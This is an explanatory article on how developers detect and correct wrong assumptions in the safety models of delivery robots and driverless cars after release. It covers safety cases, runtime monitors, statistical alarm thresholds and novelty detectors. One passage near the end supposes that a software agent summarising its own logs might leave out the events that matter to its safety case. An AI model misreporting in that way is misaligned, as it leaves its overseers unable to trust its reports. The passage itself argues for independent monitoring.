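# Updating and validating the threat and system models of autonomous systems after deployment

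## What system models and threat models are, and how they go wrong

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, some drones and medical devices, and programs that work through long tasks alone. Before release, developers write down how the system works, where it will operate, what can go wrong and who might attack it. These descriptions are models, and the argument that the system is safe depends on them. They contain assumptions about weather, traffic, equipment and people, and some of those assumptions turn out to be wrong once the system is in service. The developers then have to find the error, correct the model and check that the correction helped.

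A sidewalk delivery robot is a convenient example because it is fairly simple and its mistakes happen in public. In spring 2026, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics had about 100 robots delivering restaurant meals in Chicago, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), which the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab republished. The robots mostly drive themselves, but remote operators can step in. In 2022, Serve required an operator to watch and assist at every intersection, and to take over when a robot could not find a way around an obstacle within 30 seconds, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022). A robot can also request help from an operator, who looks through its cameras and guides it, as a South Florida reporter describes in Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*. The example below uses a simplified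 mixture of these robots that travels on sidewalks, crosses streets and has a remote operator on call.

### The basic terms

A lift also moves without a human directing each step, but *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) classes lifts and thermostats as automated systems rather than autonomous ones. Automated systems take in simple digital signals and follow fixed rules towards simple goals. An autonomous agent has to interpret images, build a picture of its surroundings, choose among goals that may conflict, plan its actions and add to its own knowledge. Its developers have to describe all of these tasks too, so there is more they can get wrong.

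A system model is an explicit description of the system's parts, behaviour, human helpers and environment, from which developers derive their safety claims. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions they designed the system for, such as places, weather, speeds and times. For the robot, it might be the sidewalks and marked crossings of one mapped district, at walking pace, except in heavy snow. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) prefer the name "operational domain model" because the idea applies to more than cars. They point out that the same humanoid robot would pose different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory.

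A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its environment. According to a brief machine-written entry, OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), a Coco robot in Miami stopped on a railway track after a hardware fault in January 2026, and a train destroyed it without injuring anyone. The fault was a cause, the robot being on the track was the hazard, and the robot's destruction was the loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, distinguish these because designers control only some of them. For example, a robot company can decide whether its robots cross railways, but not when trains arrive.

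A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments for a British defence laboratory, divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim that the developers assert without justification is an assumption. The templates also allow for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. Suppose the developers claim that the robot detects every solid obstacle. Learning that nobody tested it on clean glass would undercut the claim, which might still be true but would have weak support. If the robot crashed into a glass wall because it failed to detect it, that would rebut the claim by showing it to be false.

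### A system model and a threat model for the robot

Analysts can write a system model as a set of control loops. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. The analysts then draw a control structure, which shows where each part sends commands and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe. Last, they look for scenarios that could produce an unsafe command or keep a safe one from taking effect. Every controller, human or machine, works from a process model, meaning its current picture of the thing it controls, and a wrong picture can lead to an unsafe command.

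A small control structure for the delivery robot looks like this:

| Link | Commands or actions | Information coming back | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and wheels | Go, stop, steer | Speed, position | The robot stops within a known distance |
| Planner and sensors | None | Positions of objects and people | If one sensor misses an object, another detects it |
| Remote helper and planner | Permission to cross, steering, stop | Video, map position, requests for help | The helper sees enough and answers in time |
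| Robot and pedestrians | The robot waits or moves on | Pedestrians step aside, stop or block it | Pedestrians can get past |
| Company and helper | Training, rules | Logs, incident reports | The helper follows the rules |

*STPA Handbook*, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and all four apply to the permission to cross. If the permission never comes, the robot blocks the kerb ramp. If it comes while a car is turning into the crossing, the robot drives into the car's path. It may also come too late, when the light is about to change, or the helper may withdraw it too soon, and the robot stops in the middle of the road.

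All of this can happen without any part of the robot breaking, which is the main reason to analyse control loops as well as parts. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software blocked the thrust reversers in flight, as it should. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, the software did not detect the landing, and the aircraft ran off the end with its reversers still locked. They write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They teach the method, so this claim deserves some skepticism. Human helpers need extra care in the analysis, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes an operator model in which analysts write down what they assume the operator knows and intends.

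A threat model is an explicit description of who or what could cause harm on purpose or by exploiting a weakness, by which routes, and with what abilities. A small one for the robot, which formal methods of threat analysis would extend:

| Attacker | Route | Ability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile passer-by | Physical contact on the sidewalk | Enough strength to tip the robot over | Damage, blocked sidewalk |
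| Prankster or thief | Gestures to the helper through the camera | Knowledge that a human decides at barriers | Robot enters a road or closed area |
| Skilled saboteur | Stickers on signs or objects | Knowledge of how vision software fails | Robot misreads its surroundings |

All of these routes are realistic. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that passers-by in Los Angeles have knocked over Serve's robots. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). On a standard benchmark of resistance to such attacks, the best systems had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy. In 2022, bystanders waved a Serve robot across a police line. Nothing suggests that they meant harm, but someone with harmful intent could do the same.

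### Verification, validation and the validation of a revision

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot's three sensors all missed the glass. The company then changed the software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, and updated its perception software and hardware, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. Three different checks apply to a change like this one, and people often confuse them.

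Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the new rule is "slow down within a set distance of any mapped shelter", engineers can verify that the robot follows it by placing shelters on the map of a test track and measuring the robot's speed near them. The robot may pass every test and still hit a shelter that is missing from its map.

Validation means checking that a model or specification fits the real world and the real purpose. The National Academies distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. Here, engineers would need to check whether the shelters stand where the map shows them, and whether a lower speed gives the sensors enough time to detect a clean pane. They would also need to check whether bus shelters are the only places where a robot meets clear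 glass, which seems unlikely on a shopping street.

Validating a revision means showing that the new model does better than the old one on evidence the engineers did not use to write it, without doing worse in other situations. For the shelter rule, this would require comparing encounters with glass before and after the change, at shelters and elsewhere, and checking whether slow robots cause new problems. A month without a crash would prove little, because these crashes are so rare that such a month is likely whether or not the revision works. Coco, whose robot hit another Chicago shelter two days after Serve's, called that crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

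### Four ways a model fails

Leveson and Thomas group safety assumptions into three types: that the original model was right, that people build and operate the system as its designers assumed, and that later changes do not invalidate the model. They also list causes that analysts leave out. When repairing a model, it helps to count omissions as a kind of failure and to separate changes in the system's surroundings from changes in the system itself, because the two kinds of change call for different evidence.

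Some assumptions are false from the start. Serve relied on several sensors so that, in Kashani's words, "when one fails the others catch that failure". This holds only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Clean glass can defeat a camera and a laser sensor together because it lets light through. One doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania is therefore working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound does not pass through glass. Leveson and Thomas find the same false assumption of independence in earlier systems, including the blowout preventer of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where redundant units shared a common way of failing, and the O-ring seals of the space shuttle Challenger. A remote helper is also less independent than he or she seems, because a person who sees the street through the robot's own cameras will miss some of what the robot misses. In the Coco crash, the light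 was dull, the glass was hard to detect, and a helper chose to steer round a shelter post by going through the shelter.

An assumption can also be true at release and become false as the environment changes. Serve's robots arrived in Chicago in September 2025, and the crash came in March. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, noted that shelters collect dirt and snow in winter, which makes the glass easier to detect, and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again. The assumption that robots can detect shelter walls might then hold all winter and fail in spring, though Kumar said he was guessing about this particular crash. Aviation has a better-documented example in TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Its designers wrote down their assumption that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft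 within five nautical miles, for 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that number, and because the designers recorded it, later engineers know to watch traffic density.

A change to the system itself can make a sound assumption false. In an invented example, the robot's developers calculated that it clears a crossing before the light changes. After the shelter update, it slows down whenever a shelter stands near the far kerb, so it is still in the road when the cars start. The update works as intended but invalidates a calculation elsewhere in the model. Something like this may have destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs falsely signalled a landing when the legs unfolded, and the requirements for the landing software did not mention these false signals. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the omission seemed harmless because the software was not supposed to be running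 when the legs unfolded. Engineers then decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Last, a model can leave out a part or an interaction. In 2022, a Serve robot reached police tape at the scene of a suspected shooting near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles. The remote operator paused, then drove on after bystanders lifted the tape and waved the robot through. TechCrunch reported that one obvious step for the company afterwards was to write rules for what to do when somebody waves a robot through a barricade, which suggests that it had none. The table above has the same gap. It links pedestrians to the robot and the robot to the helper, but has no link by which a pedestrian influences the helper. A model that assumes pedestrians can step aside has another gap, because it leaves out those who can't.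 In 2019, a delivery robot blocked a Pittsburgh woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk and left her sitting in the street, as the Canadian magazine Policy Options recounts.

More data of the same kind will reveal some of these errors. If the developers assumed that helpers answer within ten seconds, a month of ordinary logs will show whether they were right. The logs will also show a change in the surroundings if someone compares this month with last month. If the analysts pool everything, a few spring trips will barely change the winter average. After a change to the system, logs from the old version provide little evidence about the parts that changed, however many miles they cover.

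Omissions are harder to detect from logs, because a log has fields only for what its designers thought of. Hazards that no sensor detects are nearly as hard to find. If every sensor misses a pane of glass and the robot happens to roll past it, the log records open space, and more driving will not reveal the glass until a robot hits it. Monitors with preset triggers can also miss omissions, since somebody has to choose what they measure. Finding these gaps requires evidence from outside the system. The police-tape incident became public because a bystander filmed it. In 2021, observers on the Northern Arizona University campus recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots in five days, plus 60 interactions of moderate risk, according to Policy Options. The study was small and covered only one campus, but its observers watched the pedestrians as well as the robots.

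### Why developers cannot complete the model before release

More effort at the design stage would have caught some of these errors, but Sifakis and Harel argue that it could not have caught them all. In standard risk analysis, engineers list the causes of danger in advance and install a remedy for each. For autonomous vehicles, Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard in nine categories, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable on a street that nobody controls. Mathematical proof cannot cover all the remaining cases either. Engineers can prove properties of a system with a fixed set of parts, or of a single function such as collision avoidance under stated conditions. But in traffic the participants come and go, and the rules that apply to them depend on where they are. No general procedure can settle every question about how such a system behaves as a whole.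 Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop at the same time and wait for ever because each obeys the right-of-way rule.

Learned components make these problems worse. Engineers specify an ordinary program in writing, but they specify an image classifier through its training examples, and the National Academies note that nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The specification therefore always has gaps, where safety depends on the assumption that inputs between known examples should get answers between the known answers. Training can also teach a classifier to rely on irrelevant features. One classifier that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

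A city street is also what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of objects turn up even inside the ODD. A novelty detector is meant to raise an alarm at unfamiliar objects, but it can miss some of them. It compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of known objects, and a trained network represents only the features that its training task required. Suppose that every obstacle in the robot's training data was opaque. The network then had no need to learn to represent transparency, so a glass wall may produce nearly the same representation as the empty sidewalk behind it and fail to trigger the alarm. Engineers can test the detector on objects that they held back from training, but the result is a fair estimate only if those objects resemble the novelties still to come. The National Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment.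 They conclude that such systems need an outer loop, in which developers detect novelties in service, collect data on them and retrain the system.

Leveson and Thomas are more hopeful about early analysis. They write that STPA can identify, during development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only in operation, whereas Sifakis and Harel list STPA among the risk-analysis methods they find hard to apply to autonomous systems. The disagreement is only partial, because Leveson and Thomas also write that no engineering process is perfect and that every system changes along with its environment, and they spend a chapter on how to check assumptions after release. A good analysis reduces the number of surprises, but neither side claims that it eliminates them.

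### The closed environment

The case against complete models rests largely on systems that operate on open streets. The Docklands Light Railway in London has run automated trains for decades, and McDermid and colleagues count it among the autonomous systems with good safety records. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, so the operator doesn't need to predict how a child, a cyclist or a police officer would behave in front of a train. A signalling system controls where the trains go. A model of this railway can be nearly complete because the operator makes many of the model's assumptions true.

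Driving inside a geo-fence, a boundary that the vehicle is not allowed to cross, is an intermediate case. Sifakis and Harel expect it to be much easier than driving anywhere, because fewer kinds of interaction occur and the operator can add sensors to the surroundings. A delivery company could similarly keep its robots off railway crossings, though its routes would be longer and it would serve fewer customers. Even on the railway, someone has to check that the fences still stand and the signals still work, but inspecting a fence is far less work than listing everything a pedestrian might do.

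## How operation can show that a model is wrong

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data a vehicle already produces or whatever their experience tells them to watch. For each claim and assumption in the safety case, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy identify what could happen in service to defeat it and arrange a way to detect it. They worked the method out on a simplified example and left its evaluation in operation to later studies.

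### From a claim to a trigger

The example is a driverless car with a component that detects objects, including pedestrians. One claim in the safety case is that this component meets a particular safety requirement. Test results support the claim, as does evidence about how engineers designed and trained the component. Relying on the test results means assuming that the test cases cover the conditions the car will meet and that the test platform resembles the real car.

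For each claim, the analysts write a challenge, a statement that would defeat the claim if true. For example, they challenge the claim that the component meets its requirement by stating that it fails to meet it in operation. Nobody has reason to believe this at release. The analysts then name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, in this case measurements of how well the component detects objects on the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the result an operational dialectic argument, because it sets possible arguments against the safety case beside the arguments for it.

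Each item of counter-evidence then needs a monitor, which collects the relevant data, and a criterion, the measure by which engineers judge those data. It also needs a trigger, the threshold fixed in advance at which the data count as counter-evidence and require a response. For the car, four of the entries look like this:

| Challenge | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component performs worse in operation than the requirement allows | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | 10 percent above the rate in testing |
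| The car operates in conditions that the developers did not predict | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images outside the range tested |
| Somebody has changed the vehicle since the tests | Reports of physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Whether the change could affect the software | Notice of a modification |
| The object-detection software has changed | Software version in use | Difference from the assessed version | An unapproved version is running |

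A monitor in this sense can be a sensor or a person who reads change reports every week. The full list includes bug reports, incident reports from the vehicles' operators, and maintenance records, where the trigger is a camera that has not been calibrated for more than six months.

The same steps would have been useful for the delivery robots in Chicago. The assumption is that one sensor catches what another misses. The challenge is that all of them can miss the same object, and the counter-evidence is a collision with something that none of them reported. An accelerometer could serve as the monitor, and the trigger could be a single bump against an object missing from the robot's map of its surroundings. A bump at low speed might then have revealed the problem with detecting glass before a robot broke any.

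When a trigger fires, engineers check every part of the safety case that depends on the data. Too many missed pedestrians could mean that the streets differ from the test streets, that another subsystem has degraded, or that somebody set the trigger badly. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. The engineers then either write a rebuttal, which explains why the safety case still holds, or take action, such as lowering the vehicles' maximum speed, keeping them out of certain places or grounding the fleet.

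The rebuttals deserve some suspicion. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that engineers might reasonably argue that no significant incidents have occurred, or that other subsystems are compensating for the weak one. Serious incidents are rare anyway, and the claim of compensation needs its own evidence because it relies on the same kind of independence that failed in the clean glass case.

### Choosing the number

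Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set their trigger 10 percent above the test rate because the component had comfortably beaten its requirement in testing. A 10 percent excess would still be safe, but it would suggest that something had changed. However, counts also vary by chance, and their example does not allow for this.

Suppose a safety case allows one missed detection per 100,000 km, and the fleet drives 1 million km a week. At that rate, the fleet would average 10 misses a week. If misses occur independently and at a constant rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k misses is e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!. An alarm set for counts more than 10 percent above average would go off at 12 or more misses. The probability of that is about 30 percent, so engineers would get a false alarm nearly one week in three and would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

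A trigger at 18 misses a week works much better. The chance of 18 or more misses in an ordinary week is about 1.4 percent, or about one false alarm every 70 weeks. If the true rate doubles, misses will average 20 a week, and the count will reach 18 in about 70 percent of weeks. The chance that it stays below 18 for two weeks in a row is about 9 percent, so the engineers would probably learn of the doubling within two weeks.

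Smaller increases take longer to detect. If the rate rises by half, the weekly trigger catches the increase in only about 25 percent of weeks. The engineers could instead total the counts over four weeks, when 40 would be expected, and set the trigger at 55. Each total would be about as likely to raise a false alarm as a weekly count, but the trigger would catch the increase in about 76 percent of four-week periods. A trigger just 10 percent above the expected count would give this few false alarms only if the engineers pooled about 48 weeks of driving, with the cars on the road throughout.

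Pooling cities can also hide a change in one of them. Suppose one city accounts for a tenth of the driving, and the miss rate there quadruples. The fleet's expected weekly count rises from 10 to 13, and the trigger at 18 fires in about 11 percent of weeks. A separate trigger for that city, set at 4 misses with 1 expected, would detect the change in about 57 percent of weeks. But if the company uses ten such triggers, at least one will fire falsely in about 17 percent of weeks even when nothing has changed. The company has to decide how many false alarms it is willing to investigate.

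All of these figures depend on misses being independent. On a foggy morning, many cars may miss pedestrians for the same reason, and the counts will then vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Engineers can check for this in the fleet's data from past weeks. A car cannot log a pedestrian it never detected, so engineers have to count misses using another sensor, a later image in which the pedestrian is closer, or people who review the video. If the second source tends to miss the same pedestrians as the first, the count will be too low, and the trigger may not fire even when the model is wrong.

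### Events too rare to count

Triggers of this kind don't work for an event predicted to happen once in several years. Suppose the safety case predicts one serious collision across the fleet every five years, or 0.2 a year. The table compares triggers for such collisions with triggers for missed detections.

| Trigger | False alarms at the claimed rate | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
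| 12 or more misses in a week | 30% of weeks | 98% |
| 18 or more misses in a week | 1.4% of weeks | 70% |
| 25 or more misses in a week | Less than 0.01% of weeks | 16% |
| 1 or more serious collisions in a year | 18% of years | 33% |
| 2 or more serious collisions in a year | 1.8% of years | 6% |

If the engineers wait for two collisions in one year before responding, they will miss a doubled rate in about 94 years out of 100. If they respond to one, they will get alarms at the old rate more than half as often as at the doubled rate. To match the weekly trigger at 18, they would need to count collisions over 50 years, the time in which they would expect 10.

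The engineers should still investigate every serious collision, because its cause can be informative even when the number of collisions is not. The crash through the bus shelter in Chicago provided almost no evidence about how often Serve's robots crash. But it disproved the assumption that one sensor catches what another misses, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim of that form.

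To detect changes in the rate of a harm, engineers use leading indicators, events such as missed detections that are more common than the harm and tend to come before it. If one in 2,600 missed pedestrians leads to a serious collision, then 10 misses a week correspond to one collision in five years, and engineers can detect a doubling in weeks instead of decades. But this depends on the ratio staying the same. If an update makes the car faster at junctions, each miss may become more dangerous while the number of misses stays at 10 a week, so engineers would not see the increased risk in the indicator.

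### Safety performance indicators

The safety standard UL 4600, written for autonomous products, requires this kind of monitoring. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Lagging SPIs count events that have already happened, such as collisions, while leading SPIs count signs of trouble, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also highly recommends that developers compare the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging results and correct the leading indicators. This addresses the problem with the ratio of misses to collisions, but slowly, because developers can make the corrections only after collisions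 have happened.

According to Ratiu and colleagues, a violated SPI means that its claim is false. That is too strict for an indicator based on counts, since the trigger at 18 misses will fire in about 1.4 percent of ordinary weeks. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach seems better here, because they treat the alarm as a reason to investigate and allow that the trigger may have been wrong.

An SPI that reports no violation shows only that the measured quantity stayed within its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the safety-case claim it monitors can still be false, because an SPI does not catch every way the claim can fail. For example, an SPI that counts hard braking will report no violation if the car hits a pedestrian without braking. Safety cases are also so large that developers can attach SPIs to only some of the claims. And the thresholds depend on what the developer means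 by "safe". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 largely leaves that definition to whoever writes the safety case. Two companies could therefore both report that all their SPIs are within limits while accepting different levels of risk.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An SPI usually needs many events before it shows anything. Out-of-distribution detectors, such as the novelty detectors described earlier, can raise an alarm over a single unfamiliar input or a batch of them, so they can serve as the monitor for the challenge that the car is operating in conditions nobody predicted.

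*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses an input x and its correct label y to describe several ways that inputs can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while the correct label for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a camera system trained on daytime images is used at night. In a semantic shift, the labels change because a new kind of object appears or an existing label comes to mean something else. The two shifts may need different responses. A blurred road sign might require a cleaner lens or a lower speed, whereas a sign that the system has never seen requires new training data.

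Some detectors raise an alarm when the classifier's highest confidence score is low. Others measure how far an input lies from the training data, or use a second network trained to reconstruct familiar images and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the main model from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model's. This is another example of shared weaknesses, because a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence will miss errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

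False alarms are a serious problem for novelty detectors because novel inputs are usually rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of novel scenes and 5 percent of ordinary ones, and one scene in 1,000 is novel. Out of 100,000 scenes, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so about 2 percent of the alarms are real. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless, and probably dangerous. Engineers can instead track changes in the total number of alarms, which works for gradual shifts such as plants growing around a farm robot. To handle a single strange object ahead of a car, they need a much better detector or a mild response, such as slowing down.

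If the detector raises no alarm, the input resembled the training data by the detector's measure, but the system may still give the wrong answer. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its ODD, and a good detector should flag it. The car may also meet a European sign that appeared in only a few training images. A third sign may have appeared often enough, but the model failed to learn it because of how engineers set up the training. Images of this sign are familiar, so a detector that checks only for unfamiliar data has no basis for flagging them. Hodge and colleagues also found that detectors may do well on the kinds of novelty their developers had in mind and poorly on others.

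### Checking the real car against a proved model

Some controllers are simple enough that engineers can prove them safe, at least within a model of the physics. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v with a gap of d metres, and the model assumes that the brakes slow it by at least b metres per second every second. The car then needs at most v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it can avoid the obstacle as long as

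d ≥ v²/(2b).

Braking keeps the stopping distance within the gap, because the gap shrinks by v metres per second and the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast. The controller can therefore put off braking until its next decision only if the stopping distance will still be within the gap then.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for proofs of this kind, which combine a computer's decisions with physical motion. A typical result has the form A → [α*]S, where α* is the loop of control decisions and motion, repeated any number of times. This means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after every possible run of the loop. To prove it, engineers find an invariant, such as the inequality above, that is true at the start, stays true after each pass through the loop and implies S.

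The proof is about the model, and the real car will differ from the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking whether the two match while the system runs. At short intervals, a monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from the previous measurements to the latest ones. If b is 6, a braking car should lose at least 0.6 metres per second of speed in a tenth of a second. Suppose that on wet leaves it loses only 0.3. No run of the model fits these measurements, so the monitor reports a violation. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 18.75 metres to stop if the model is right, but 37.5 metres if the brakes are half as effective.

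A monitor that only checked whether the car had hit something would detect the problem too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, which can often stop after an error and try something else. They therefore derive the monitor from the proof, so that it checks the conditions for future safety, such as the stopping distance. They also prove that the derived monitor is correct, because if it had an error, the proof might not apply to the car.

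When the monitor reports a violation, a simpler fallback controller takes over. If the main controller has issued a bad command, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the brakes or the motor, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system then stays safe. A mismatch in the physics is harder to handle because the monitor can detect it only from its effects. For that case, their guarantee covers recovery within the model, provided the fallback steps in when the violation starts. On the wet leaves, emergency braking would rely on the same brakes that have just performed worse than the model allows. The alarm may therefore come too late to protect that car, though it is still excellent evidence that the model is wrong.

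Engineers can include some wheel slip and sensor error in the model from the start, and the 2018 work extends the method to such models. With enough slip in the model, the wet leaves would cause no violation. But the car would have to keep a longer gap on dry roads too, so the developers must choose between more alarms and more cautious driving.

A silent ModelPlex monitor shows more than a silent SPI or novelty detector. It shows that the measured behaviour fits the proved model, within the stated limits on sensor error, so the proof applies to what the real system has just done. But the monitor covers only the property that the engineers proved and the objects in the model. If the car's sensors miss a glass wall, d is the distance to whatever stands behind the glass, and the inequality holds until the car hits the glass. Engineers also cannot monitor every property they prove, because some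 depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour and others take too long to check (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*).

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, used the method to produce verified controllers and monitors, which they evaluated on commodity robotics hardware. This is a harder test than a worked example, but a much easier one than years of service on public streets.

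### Safety cases that change in service

Someone has to connect the data from all of these monitors to the safety case. A dynamic safety case, or dynamic assurance case, is one that incorporates evidence from operation. The idea is at least a decade old, but practice seems to lag behind it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that developers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

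Their own study, published in November 2025, is about a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The researchers modelled this controller and used a program to check every sequence of events possible in the model. They confirmed, among other things, that the controller can never get stuck in a state with no next step. They also built a second model with probabilities for radiation, battery loss and entry into forbidden areas, which can be used to calculate, for example, how likely the robot is to finish its patrol. A tool they wrote reruns the second model's checks whenever someone saves a change to its required properties, and then rewrites the matching part of the safety case.

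In this plan, each claim that depends on operation has a label linking it to a monitor. The monitor might check an assumption about the sensors or continuously score confidence in the claim. If confidence falls below a threshold, such as 0.95, the claim reopens. Engineers then decide which evidence to regenerate first, based on how much each piece costs and how critical the claim is.

The researchers have carried out only the pre-deployment part of this plan. The monitors, the confidence scores and the automatic analysis of changes are future work. People still have to insert the labels by hand, and the robot's mission is an illustrative scenario. The study therefore shows that a program can keep a safety case consistent with a changing model, but it provides no evidence that operating data would reveal errors in the model.

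Even the automated part depends on people to write the right properties. The researchers describe one property as a guarantee that a radiation warning always triggers the slower mode. But their formula requires that the robot will at some point be in the slower mode during a warning. A robot that ignored its first warning and obeyed its second could satisfy that formula. If a tool copies the description into the safety case and marks it "true", the case will claim more than anyone has proved.

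Other recent work is at a similar stage. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) covers more systems, including a mail delivery robot and the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, but its evidence comes from verifying models of their software. Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda in which a verified controller takes over from a learned one when a monitor finds that an assumption no longer holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that every robot's safety case state which observations require the operator to restrict or revalidate the robot. That would make triggers like Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's part of the safety case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense treat a system as assured only while someone keeps revalidating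 it.

A software agent may help produce the evidence about its own safety, for instance by summarising its own logs, and may leave out the events that matter. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that safety cases for agents should therefore record which evidence AI tools generated, along with each change in assumptions and each event that invalidates a claim. Changes may also come too fast for people to update the case by hand, which makes automation more attractive but also makes it more important that some of the monitoring data come from a source the agent does not control.

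### Challenges that nobody foresaw

The main objection to these methods is that people can monitor only for challenges they have already thought of. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's analysts look for events that they can foresee, and engineers choose the quantities that SPIs measure. Even a ModelPlex monitor, which can detect a mismatch whatever its cause, checks only the variables in the model. Ratiu and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, saying that there may be no sufficient set of SPIs for a complex system in an open world.

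Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, which check whether the other indicators are working and can help engineers detect failures that nobody predicted. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another does so when engineers investigate a violation and cannot find its cause. A third detects violations that continue after engineers thought they had fixed the problem. For example, if a robot drives through a glass wall while every indicator is normal, the engineers know that their indicators are incomplete, even if nobody had considered glass. Ratiu and colleagues describe the list as a starting point and have yet to validate it.

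The first of these alarms comes only after a loss. Reviews of near misses can provide some of the same information earlier, if the reviewers ask what happened and do not merely sort events into existing categories. A log of unexplained events, such as sudden stops with no known cause, also helps. Ten such stops at similar junctions suggest that something is missing from the model, although a single stop may mean nothing.

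Reports from outsiders are valuable because outsiders do not share the developers' assumptions. Examples are the bystanders who filmed delivery robots and the people outside Waymo, the driverless taxi company, who found that its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy already count reports from vehicle operators as a monitor, but only reports of possibly hazardous incidents involving object detection trigger it. A company using this monitor would also need someone to read the complaints that fit no category, and to add a new challenge to the safety case when one of them turns out to be right. Legal duties to report certain events can help, although they too apply mainly to events that somebody thought to list.

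These measures catch some unforeseen errors, usually after they have affected somebody. They do little about errors that have not yet caused a loss, a near miss or odd behaviour that a person might report. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend periodic reviews of the whole safety case even when nothing has triggered one, and such a review may be the only chance of finding these errors before an accident.

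## A revised system model tested on the road: Waymo and school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side to protect children crossing the road. In autumn 2025, people outside Waymo found that its driverless taxis were breaking this rule. Waymo identified a cause and updated its software, but its cars then passed more stopped buses. Waymo's explanation, the regulator's questions and a school district's complaint are public, so outsiders can check how well the revised model worked.

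### How the violations came to light

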